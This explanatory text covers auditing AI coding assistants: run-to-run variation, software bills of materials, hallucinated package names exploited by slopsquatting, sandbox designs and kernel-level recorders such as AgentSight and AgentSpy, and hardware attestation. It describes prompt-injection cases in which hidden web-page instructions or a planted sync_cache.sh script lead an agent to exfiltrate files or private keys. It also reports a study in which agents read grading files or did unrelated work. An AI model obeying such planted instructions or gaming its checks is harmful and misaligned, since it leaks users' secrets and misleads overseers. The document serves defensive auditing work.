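A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same code. It may not, partly because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. With a limited number of digits, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding.

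Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in 2025 as a major reason answers vary. The effect on each score is tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies a related effect in requests sent one at a time. When a server reuses saved calculations for the start of a prompt, it processes fewer tokens at once, which can also change the answer.

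An auditor who returns after six months faces bigger changes. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, package A may have a new version, and the web pages the assistant read may have changed. Some models do not let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports for GPT-5.

The differences between runs can be trivial. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six versions of a file in 50 runs at temperature zero. The versions differed only in details such as variable names, spacing and comments, but each would have had a different hash. Runs can diverge more on longer tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in which benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single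 run the researchers counted.

Engineers have made progress on removing the variation that comes from the server. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affects the result, but this can be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), this approach cut a server's total output by 56% when only one of its 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* instead generates text at normal speed, then checks the requests that need repeatable answers and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (August 2026) reports identical output for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the server processed a prompt alone or in a batch of 32. The test used a fixed random seed and at most eight tokens of output per prompt, far less than a coding session produces.

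These methods require the auditor to use the same model, software and settings, and to supply the same tool results. Under those conditions, a mismatch is good evidence that the record is wrong or incomplete. With an ordinary hosted model, a mismatch is almost no evidence of a problem, since an accurate log could easily lead to different code the second time. A match shows that the model can produce this code from this request, but not that it did so in the original session. If the original context included planted instructions, the model would follow them again in an exact repeat.

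Repeated runs are more useful for testing a particular suspicion. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes restoring a session to a chosen step, changing something and letting the model continue. An auditor could restore the CSV session to the moment before the install command and run it 20 times with the suspicious web page and 20 times without it. If the model chose package A 18 times with the page and 3 times without, the page very probably influenced the choice. The auditor can run this test only while the provider still offers the original model.

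## What does a bill of materials reveal about an assistant's changes?

If someone finds a security flaw in package A, the team needs to know which of its releases contain that package. A build receipt may leave it out, and a matching rebuild would include the package without naming it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is designed for this purpose and lists the components in a release. The idea comes from manufacturing, and *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces it to the itemised engineering drawings of weapons makers in the First World War.

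### Fields and formats

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published seven minimum elements for an SBOM. The table applies them to the CSV service, with an invented version number.

| Element | Entry for package A |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Whoever produces package A |
| Component name | package-a |
| Version | 2.3.0 |
| Other unique identifiers | A package URL, which combines the registry, name and version |
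| Dependency relationship | The CSV service needs package A, which needs four other packages |
| Author of the SBOM data | Whoever made the list |
| Timestamp | When they made it |

The package URL is the most useful field for searching. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3", which means version 2.5.3 of facenet-pytorch from PyPI, Python's package registry. A 2025 draft from the US cybersecurity agency CISA would add the component's licence and hash, the name of the tool that made the SBOM, and whether it ran before, during or after the build.

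Most SBOMs use one of two formats. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, came out in 2011 to help companies track software licences. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released CycloneDX in 2018, mainly to trace vulnerabilities. Both can now hold much the same information, but Wang and colleagues found that generators, the programs that make SBOMs, gave inconsistent results when they described the same software in different formats.

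### Where the list comes from

The contents of an SBOM depend on what the generator reads. A manifest is a file where a developer or an assistant lists the packages a project needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lockfile records the exact version the package manager chose for every package, including packages that other packages need.

| Source | What the SBOM can include | What it tends to miss |
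|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Packages that somebody asked for by name | Packages that those packages need, and often exact versions |
| Lockfile | Exact versions of everything the package manager chose | Code that arrived without the package manager |
| Build | Packages that the build actually resolved | Copied code, and anything the program downloads later |
| Finished artifact | Packages that left identifiable files in the artifact | Development tools, and packages that lost their names when somebody merged or renamed their files |

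An assistant's manifest can misstate which packages its code needs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three coding agents 50 programming tasks in four languages. They compared the packages each agent declared, those the package manager installed and those the program loaded when it ran. Agents given the same tasks agreed on as little as 7% of the packages they declared, and the largest gap was between the declared and loaded packages. Even a correct manifest can omit installed packages. If it names only pandas, a popular Python package for data analysis, the package manager installs five more, so an SBOM made from the manifest lists only one of the six.

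According to *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), assistants give versions for 75% of the packages they add. For the other quarter, an auditor needs the lockfile or the build's records to see which version the project used.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular SBOM generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which could pass a release gate that only checks whether an SBOM exists. For JavaScript, cdxgen tried to install the packages and work out the full list, but for Rust it read only the manifest and found 3.2% of the packages.

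A team can sometimes create a missing lockfile afterwards. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, created lockfiles automatically for 96.4% of the Rust projects that lacked one, but only 19.1% of the Python projects. They recommend the method for older projects. However, a lockfile created six months after a release may contain newer dependency versions than the release did, so the auditor of the CSV service needs the lockfile that the build used.

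### The CSV service before and after

Suppose the team kept that lockfile, and the auditor makes one SBOM from the version before the assistant's change and one from the version after.

| What the assistant added | SBOM before | SBOM after |
|---|---|---|
| Package A | Not listed | Listed as a direct dependency |
| The four packages that package A needs | Not listed | Listed as dependencies of package A |
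| The 60-line parser copied from a library | Not listed | Not listed |

The comparison takes seconds and reveals five new packages, although the assistant asked for only one. A reviewer who read the three edited files might not have noticed the other four. But the SBOM doesn't show that the parser also came from outside.

The parser is missing because the generator reads the package manager's files, and the package manager wasn't used to copy the parser. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* that when developers copy, rename or repackage a component, it loses the identity that vulnerability databases use, although the vulnerable code is still there. They cite earlier research that found 419 vulnerable variants of a single version of a Java library, org.json. They expect AI code generators to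 make the problem more common, because these tools tend to write code directly into a project rather than add a dependency.

Some generators try to guess which components the lockfiles omit. cdxgen, for example, looks for file names that contain a name and a version number, such as "jquery-3.2.1", and gives these components a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lockfile. Prado and colleagues counted 786 such components that were missing from the JavaScript lockfiles. The method also produced nonsense entries, including "for@license". It would not find the CSV parser, because the assistant pasted the code into one of the project's own files.

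Someone who knows about the parser can add it by hand. CycloneDX has a field for a component's variants, and SPDX has a relationship for the same purpose. But Rasheed and colleagues found that popular vulnerability scanners treat variants inconsistently, so a correct entry may not lead to an alert. The person also has to know where the code came from. The session log would help if the assistant opened the library's source. If the model reproduced the parser from its training data, the log would contain the code but not its origin.

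### Rewritten functions and temporary tools

An assistant can also write its own version of a library function. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a team that needed a file converter, considered several existing packages, and asked Claude to write one instead. An hour later, the team had a 1,400-line library and 1,500 lines of tests. The library worked on the first try with the team's sample files.

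This can be worthwhile, since the team no longer depends on a stranger's future updates. The SBOM also gets shorter, which can make the product look simpler than it is. The 1,400 lines still need checking, now without bug reports from other users. If the converter has the same flaw as an established package, an announcement about that package will not alert anyone to the flaw in the converter.

An SBOM can also miss packages that a program fetches while it runs. Package A might download a plug-in the first time a user uploads an unusual file. Neither an SBOM made from the lockfile nor a scan of the release archive would include that plug-in. Vangala and Malik addressed this kind of gap by tracing what each program loaded while it ran. Such a trace is good evidence about one run, but a run with an ordinary test file might never trigger the download.

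It is debatable whether a bill of materials should include tools that developers use only for testing or building. Customers may not care about these tools, because they are not in the finished product, but they run on developers' machines and build servers, where they can steal credentials or alter a release. Prado and colleagues therefore recommend two SBOMs, one for development and one for the deployed product. Both would still omit a package that the assistant installed, ran and removed before the commit.

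### How accurate are SBOMs?

Published estimates of agreement between generators of software bills of materials (SBOMs) range from almost none to perfect. Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python, first in October 2024 and again with newer versions a year later, and collected 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, the package lists from different generators agreed by 7.84% to 12.77% on average, depending on the language. Fewer than 20% of the licences were correct. Newer versions of some generators also gave different results from earlier ones, so an auditor who updates a generator and runs it again may see changes that don't come from the software being audited.

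Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran Syft and Trivy on lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two generators agreed completely and found all of the almost 272,000 dependencies in those files. They conclude that ambiguity in the manifests, rather than the generators, caused the problems reported in earlier studies.

A perfect score in this test means the generator copied the lockfile correctly. The CSV service's SBOM would score 100% even though the parser is missing from it, because the parser is missing from the lockfile too. Zhou and colleagues left out npm, JavaScript's main package manager, because Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs from its lockfiles.

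Prado and colleagues tested JavaScript with newer versions of both generators, and found that lockfiles do not settle every disagreement.

| Generator | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Most of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft and Trivy leave out many development packages by design, and Prado and colleagues counted these as missing. In one npm project, Syft found all 2,249 packages for the finished product and none of the 4,930 for development. In projects using two other package managers, it listed both kinds. Trivy is meant to leave out development packages everywhere, but a bug lets through some of the packages they depend on. Trivy's score for Rust is also lower than the perfect score Zhou and colleagues reported, perhaps because the studies used different versions and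 projects.

SBOM tools can also report different names for the same package. JavaScript developers can install a package under an alias, and in one project "react-dom" was an alias for a different package, @hot-loader/react-dom. Syft reported the real name, while Trivy and cdxgen reported the alias. Anyone who searched the Trivy or cdxgen SBOM for the real name would have missed the package.

The SBOMs also lacked some of the minimum elements. None of the three generators filled in the supplier for any component. Only cdxgen regularly included hashes, for about 98% of components. If a build used an altered copy of package A, an SBOM without hashes would list it the same way as the genuine package. Signing an SBOM as an attestation does not add the missing fields.

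### When the package is a mistake

A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can collect these invented names by asking models programming questions, then publish malware under one of them. The next time a model suggests that name to a developer, the install command works and the malware runs on the developer's machine.

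In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early test by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli", although the correct package had a slightly different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems that copy every new package.

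Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) published the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!*. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The share of invented names ran from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, was in between at 4.80%. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who published a malicious package under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

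Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python packages across eight models, some of them very small. Giving the models reference material to consult cut this rate to 11.5%.

Attackers do not seem to register most of these names. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware.

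These rates come from single answers to questions, and Churilov did not test agents that install packages themselves. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for another, so fewer invented names should remain in its finished code. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds, and checking only that the package exists won't catch the problem either. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

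Suppose the assistant invented the name of package A and an attacker had registered it. The SBOM would list the correct name, version and package URL, and perhaps the correct hash. The lockfile would match, and a build receipt could be valid. All these records would be accurate because the software does contain package A, but an SBOM has no field for the package that the assistant should have chosen.

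An auditor would have to look up each new package in the registry. A package is suspicious if it was first released only weeks before the session, if its publisher is unknown, or if its name is one letter away from that of a popular package. More than half of the 104 shared names in Churilov's study were one edit away from the name of a real package. None of these signs proves an attack, since honest developers publish new packages every day.

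### Models as components

An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets in an AI system, with details such as licences, training settings and known limitations. CycloneDX added fields for this in 2023, and SPDX in version 3.0. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, point out that these fields can identify a dataset but do not verifiably link it to the model trained on it. They propose a format that adds signed links.

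Existing documentation leaves many fields of an AI bill of materials empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP program to generate and score bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They covered the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the best was 68.7. Only 39.35% of the bills named a dataset, and 16.74% mentioned technical limitations. Almost all had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that wasn't placeholder text.

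The score measures the program that generates the bills as well as the models' documentation. Every bill got the full 20 points for required fields such as the name and version of the format, which the program can supply for any model. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations. Model cards, the documents that accompany models on the site, often cover these subjects, so the program probably failed to extract some of what was there. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the program extracts data may affect which fields appear.

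An AI bill of materials for the CSV service would probably give the auditor no information about the assistant. If the service used a small language model to guess the meaning of spreadsheet columns, the bill should list that model, because it runs inside the product and its errors affect users directly. The model that wrote the import function is not part of the product, and the service would keep working if the provider withdrew that model. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026), which presents a generator for SPDX, describes an inventory of an AI system's own models, datasets, training set-up and supporting software, with no entry for an assistant that helped write the code.

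A team could name the assistant and its model in CycloneDX, which has a section for describing how a component was made, or in SPDX 3.0, which has a relationship for tools used in making it. However, there is no common rule for doing so, and a generator that reads lockfiles cannot identify which assistant edited the code. The "tools" entry at the top of a CycloneDX file can also mislead an auditor, because it normally names the program that made the SBOM, such as cdxgen, and not the program that wrote the software.

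### Are SBOMs just paperwork?

Companies increasingly make SBOMs because customers or laws require them, and sceptics complain that nobody then reads the files. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone uses the SBOMs.

The best argument for SBOMs is that they help companies find affected products after someone announces a serious flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j. According to Zhang and colleagues, the flaw was in the dependencies of more than 10 million software projects. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained the library, because another package had brought it in. A company with an accurate SBOM for every release could have searched them for the affected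 versions of Log4j, then warned the customers who had those releases.

The same search would work for the five packages in the CSV service. It matters more when an assistant chose the packages, because the developers may not remember that they are there. The search would also work for an invented package once somebody had identified it as malware. The team has to keep an SBOM for each release, because an SBOM for only the latest version won't show what a customer installed last spring. If the malicious package was a testing tool, the team also needs the development SBOM.

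An SBOM can also help catch vulnerable dependencies before a release. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to dependencies by people and coding agents. The agents chose a version that already had a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time. A scanner that compares the SBOM with a vulnerability database can detect these versions, which ordinary tests would not reveal.

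Scanners also raise many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 projects by hand and confirmed only nine, so 92% were false. The main reason was that the projects contained the vulnerable package but never ran the vulnerable part of it. The sample is small, and the rate would probably differ elsewhere. But developers who get a dozen false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore the alerts, and then the SBOM becomes paperwork. Zhou and colleagues report that automatically checking which functions a project calls removed 62% of the false alarms.

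A supplier can also publish a statement that a vulnerability does not affect its product, in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), and a scanner can use this to suppress the alert. Rasheed and colleagues show how this can hide a real vulnerability. Suppose one of the four extra packages has a flaw, and the makers of package A correctly state that package A never uses the faulty function. The CSV service is still vulnerable if the assistant wrote code in it that calls the function directly. The statement covers only package A's use of the function, but scanners did not apply such limits consistently, so an auditor should check the service's own code before dismissing the alert.

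## What can a sandbox record that the assistant does not report?

If the assistant installs a testing tool, runs it and removes it before the commit, neither an SBOM nor the session log will show what the tool did on the machine. To find out, somebody has to record the activity from outside the assistant. A sandbox is a convenient place to do this because it already limits what the assistant's commands can reach.

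The sandbox's limits and records both depend on the kernel, the central part of an operating system. A program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A recorder that collects system calls does not rely on the harness or on the model's account of its work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts the kernel's audit trail with an assistant's transcript, which the assistant's own tools can change.

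### Four kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of operating-system rules. Commands run on the developer's usual system, among the developer's own files, and the kernel refuses any request that breaks the rules. According to gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, a program under such rules still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so an attack on a part of the kernel that the rules leave exposed can compromise the whole machine. This setup is convenient for recording, though, because a recorder in the host's kernel can capture every system call.

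A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. All the containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, so one recorder in the kernel can monitor them all.

gVisor's own sandbox puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs in user space, which means that the host treats it as an ordinary application. If a sandboxed program asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own list and the host's kernel never receives the request. This improves the isolation but hides the activity from a recorder in the host's kernel. InfoQ (2022) reports that the security monitor Falco did not work with gVisor until version 0.32.1, which takes its events from the Sentry instead. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, the Sentry can send every system call to a separate process outside the sandbox. Voznika (2022),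 in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gives the example of an intruder who writes a script on a web server and makes it executable. The outside process can raise an alert at that step, or shut down the container.

Amazon's Firecracker runs each job in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that the program managing these machines has 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative. One server can start up to 150 of these virtual machines per second, so a team could easily use a new one for every session. A recorder on the host can capture the machine's network traffic and virtual disk. A recorder normally has to run inside the virtual machine to capture system calls in detail, and an assistant with administrator rights might be able to interfere with it there.

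| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Where a recorder can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and usually the developer's files | The host's kernel |
| Container | The kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through the Sentry's restricted calls | A separate process connected to the Sentry |
| Firecracker | The hardware and a small managing program | The guest's kernel for system calls; the host for network traffic and the disk |

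*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places such systems on a spectrum by how many functions they move out of the host's kernel. A recorder on the host captures less detail with each move, so a team that changes its sandbox should check that its recorder still works. Companies often use several kinds of sandbox. Willison reports that Anthropic uses gVisor for its chatbot, operating-system rules for Claude Code on a developer's machine, and a full virtual machine for its agent Claude Cowork.

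### What current assistants limit by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a developer switches it on, shell commands and the programs they start can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They can still read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain credentials. The list of permitted network addresses starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the developer the first time a command needs a new address.

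Anthropic says this sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and local MCP servers. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks, so an auditor needs to know the settings.

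OpenAI's Codex starts with stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 commands on a developer's machine have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network. The cloud version can go online during set-up to install the project's listed dependencies, but the assistant then works offline unless the team allows internet access. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

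GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default. Its list of permitted addresses includes the main package registries, so the assistant can install dependencies without approval. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps auditors because the record of the attempt stays with the change. The firewall does not cover MCP servers or the project's set-up steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

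These defaults mainly limit what a command can do. Codex can also export events about approvals and tool results, but this export is off by default and, like a session log, does not cover child processes.

### Following package A's install script

The session log records the installation of package A as a single tool call, but many package managers let a package run its own script during installation, for example to download a component that suits the user's processor. Some package managers block these scripts unless the developer allows them. Suppose package A's script ran and a recorder captured the following hypothetical events.

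| Event | Process | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant's shell | Started the package manager |
| 2 | Package manager | Read the file with the developer's registry credentials |
| 3 | Package manager | Connected to the registry and wrote the files of five packages |
| 4 | Package manager | Started package A's install script |
| 5 | Install script | Read the same credentials file |
| 6 | Install script | Connected to files.example.net |
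| 7 | Install script | Wrote a program to the developer's home folder |

The tool call in the session log corresponds to event 1. Events 4 to 7 could be missing from the log, because a script doesn't have to print anything.

The recorder also has to log which process started which. The package manager may need the credentials to log in to a private registry, so event 2 is normal. The install script's read of them in event 5 is much harder to explain. A plain list of files would show only that something read the credentials twice.

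With Claude Code's sandbox on, event 7 would fail because the home folder is outside the project. The developer would normally see a prompt about files.example.net, but only after the script had read the credentials. Copilot's firewall would block the connection and add a warning to the pull request, unless somebody had allowed that address. A Codex user would have to allow network access for the installation to work. Doing this in the settings would also let the script reach any address, unless the user enabled a separate proxy to restrict destinations.

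Blocking an action also limits the evidence an auditor can collect. If the sandbox refuses event 6, the script may stop, and nobody will find out what it would have done next. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) therefore let suspicious code run to the end in an isolated virtual machine and examine the record afterwards. The auditor of the CSV service could do this by installing the same version of package A in a new virtual machine with fake credentials. This is a good way to find out what the package can do, but it may not reproduce what happened on the developer's machine, because the script might download something different six months later or behave differently in a test.

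### Comparing the disk before and after

A simpler method is to hash every file before and after the session, then list the files added, changed or deleted. Virtual machines suit this method because Firecracker starts each one from a chosen disk image. Bühler and colleagues build one image for each type of task and reuse it unchanged, so every run of that type starts from the same state. Docker has a command that lists the files changed since a container started.

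For the CSV import, the auditor would expect three edited files, the folders of five packages, an updated lockfile and some temporary files. The new program in the home folder would stand out, even if no recorder was running when the script wrote it. The comparison would also find changes made through the assistant's file tools, if those tools worked on the same disk.

Comparing the disk image before and after a session would not show which process wrote a program. It would also miss the theft of a password, because reading a file does not change its contents, and any tool that the assistant installed and then completely removed. Some folders never reach the disk image. gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that a sandbox's temporary folder often exists only inside that sandbox, so a comparison from the host would miss anything a script put there. Caches and logs also change in every session, and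 a busy project may produce thousands of harmless differences.

### AgentSight and its successors

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to connect system events to the conversation that caused them. Their recorder uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. One set of probes captures new processes, opened files and network connections. Another reads the assistant's conversation with the model, capturing text before the program's encryption library encrypts it or after the library decrypts it.

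AgentSight then links each model reply to later events in three ways:

1. It follows the chain of processes back to the assistant.
2. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
3. It searches the events for file names, addresses or commands that appeared in the reply.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test, an assistant was building a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and it sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly judged that the actions did not fit the task. The demonstration is convincing, but a single attack doesn't show how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

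Zheng and colleagues measured how much the AgentSight recorder slowed Claude Code on three jobs, running each job three times with the recorder and three times without.

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. With so few runs, some of the difference may come from variation in the model's response time. Recording still seems to add little time compared with the length of the session.

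Two systems from autumn 2026 build on this approach. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files from one process to another. It marks the assistant's process and every process that it starts. It also marks any file that a marked process writes and any program that later reads that file. In the test, an assistant's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. An ordinary application log could not be used to trace the file past that point. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of an artificial workload.

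This would help if package A's script left a file for another program to pick up after the session. But the marks disappear when the machine restarts and sometimes when it runs short of memory. Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when its child ends, even if the parent never used the child's results, so some of its links are false. It misses files that a program reads through memory mapping and does not follow network connections. It records only operations that succeeded, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere for blocked attempts.

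AgentSpy uses fixed rules instead of a second model to judge the events. It runs the assistant in a Firecracker virtual machine and can raise an alert when a process reads credentials, changes files outside the workspace, runs programs from untrusted places, gains extra privileges or contacts addresses that are not on the task's list. Bühler and colleagues give the example of instructions that tell an assistant to run a script, sync_cache.sh, which uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check the user expected. The session log contains one successful command, while the system record shows a program opening a private key and connecting to an unknown server. In tests, the rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

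Bühler and colleagues also ran Codex three times with each of three models on 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the assistant did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. It read the files used to grade its work in 7%, which made passing the tests weak evidence of success in those cases. It did not use the developers' guidance in 17%. The researchers found these cases by reading AgentSpy's reports themselves, because the test results did not reveal them. They detected no significant difference in running time with and without the recorder.

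To compare two runs, AgentSpy calculates what share of the run's commands, file accesses and connections each item accounts for. For each of these three types, the similarity is:

similarity = (sum of the smaller shares) / (sum of the larger shares)

Suppose one session makes 80% of its connections to the package registry and 20% to GitHub, and another splits its connections equally between the two. The smaller shares (50% and 20%) add up to 0.7 and the larger ones (80% and 50%) to 1.3, so the similarity is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. AgentSpy then averages the results for the three types. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to one another than were the runs in a set that included runs of a different task.

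An auditor could use this measure to find sessions to examine more closely, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing because normal runs vary so much. With one of the models, the average similarity between runs of the same task was only 0.60.

AgentSpy starts recording after set-up, so it does not record the dependencies installed during that phase. It would record the assistant's own command to install package A, but once the team merges the change, package A becomes one of the project's listed dependencies, and the next session may install it during set-up. Copilot's firewall does not cover set-up steps either. In the cloud version of Codex, set-up is the phase with network access, and the only one in which the project's configured secrets are available. A team should therefore record set-up too, especially after an assistant has added a package.

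### What system records leave out

System records do not show why a process did something. If package A's script downloads a program from files.example.net, the recorded events look much the same whether the program is a useful component or malware. Zheng and colleagues use the session's prompts to interpret such events, but an install script has no prompt of its own. To tell which it is, the auditor has to examine the downloaded file, which is possible only if somebody kept a copy.

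Encryption hides the contents of most network traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the hostname that a program asks for but does not decrypt the connection by default, so an auditor may learn that a script contacted an address without learning what it sent. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to reach a different host from the one it named, so the recorded address may be wrong. A team can instead use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* logs allowed and blocked traffic, and uses decryption to restrict access to particular pages on a site. The decrypted record will need the same protection as a session log.

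A program can also take unwanted actions through an address on the permitted list. The registry that supplies package A may accept new packages from developers as well. If the install script used the stolen credentials to publish something there, the network record might show only two connections to a permitted address. Anthropic gives a similar warning about GitHub, which an assistant often needs for its work but where anyone with an account can store data.

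A sandbox may not record what a request does to another computer. If the assistant deletes a record from a remote database, the local disk doesn't change, and the system log contains little more than the command and the connection. The auditor needs the database's own logs, which may belong to another company.

The volume of events is also a problem. Zheng and colleagues counted 3,153 events from a team of six assistants, even after merging related ones. In one of AgentSpy's examples, one piece of code made 35 connections to look up seven titles. Recorders therefore filter what they collect. AgentSpy leaves out many calls on files that are already open, so its record shows that a process opened a file but not which parts it read. Someone has to choose these filters before the session, when nobody knows what an auditor will need.

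Work done outside the sandbox, such as edits by Claude Code's built-in file tools, may be missing from the sandbox's record. Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container or similar environment to cover that work. Even then, a developer can edit the same project in another window. Isolation has also sometimes failed, so an empty record does not prove that nothing happened outside the isolated environment.

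### Using secure hardware to identify the environment

An auditor also has to trust whoever ran the sandbox. A company could temporarily switch off the recorder, or run the session on an ordinary laptop and fake a plausible system log afterwards. Remote attestation makes this harder by using a processor that can identify the software in a virtual machine and sign a statement about it. AMD and Intel sell server processors that can do this and also encrypt the virtual machine's memory to keep the host's operator from reading it.

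The process has five steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of its initial contents. Depending on the set-up, this covers the kernel and its settings as well as the first program that runs.
2. The person or service checking the machine sends it a new random number.
3. Software in the virtual machine requests a report, which contains the hash and up to 64 bytes of data that the software supplies, including the random number.
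4. The processor's security system signs the report with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one for the approved sandbox.

The random number shows that the report isn't a copy from an earlier session. A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 of the 64 bytes, so the recorder can also add a hash of its finished log, which links the log to the environment that produced it. For the CSV import, somebody would have had to do all this at the end of the session, because an auditor cannot send a random number to a virtual machine that shut down six months ago. The auditor would also need to find out what the expected hash stands for, preferably by rebuilding the sandbox's image from its source.

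A valid report is good evidence that the approved sandbox started on genuine hardware, but it does not show that the assistant's work was right. The initial hash does not cover files that arrive later, so package A's script could run in a correctly attested sandbox and read whatever the rules allowed. The report also does not identify the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The provider would have to attest those servers separately, and the auditor would still have to trust that the chip maker had protected its keys and designed the hardware without serious flaws.

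## How can the records be linked and checked before release?

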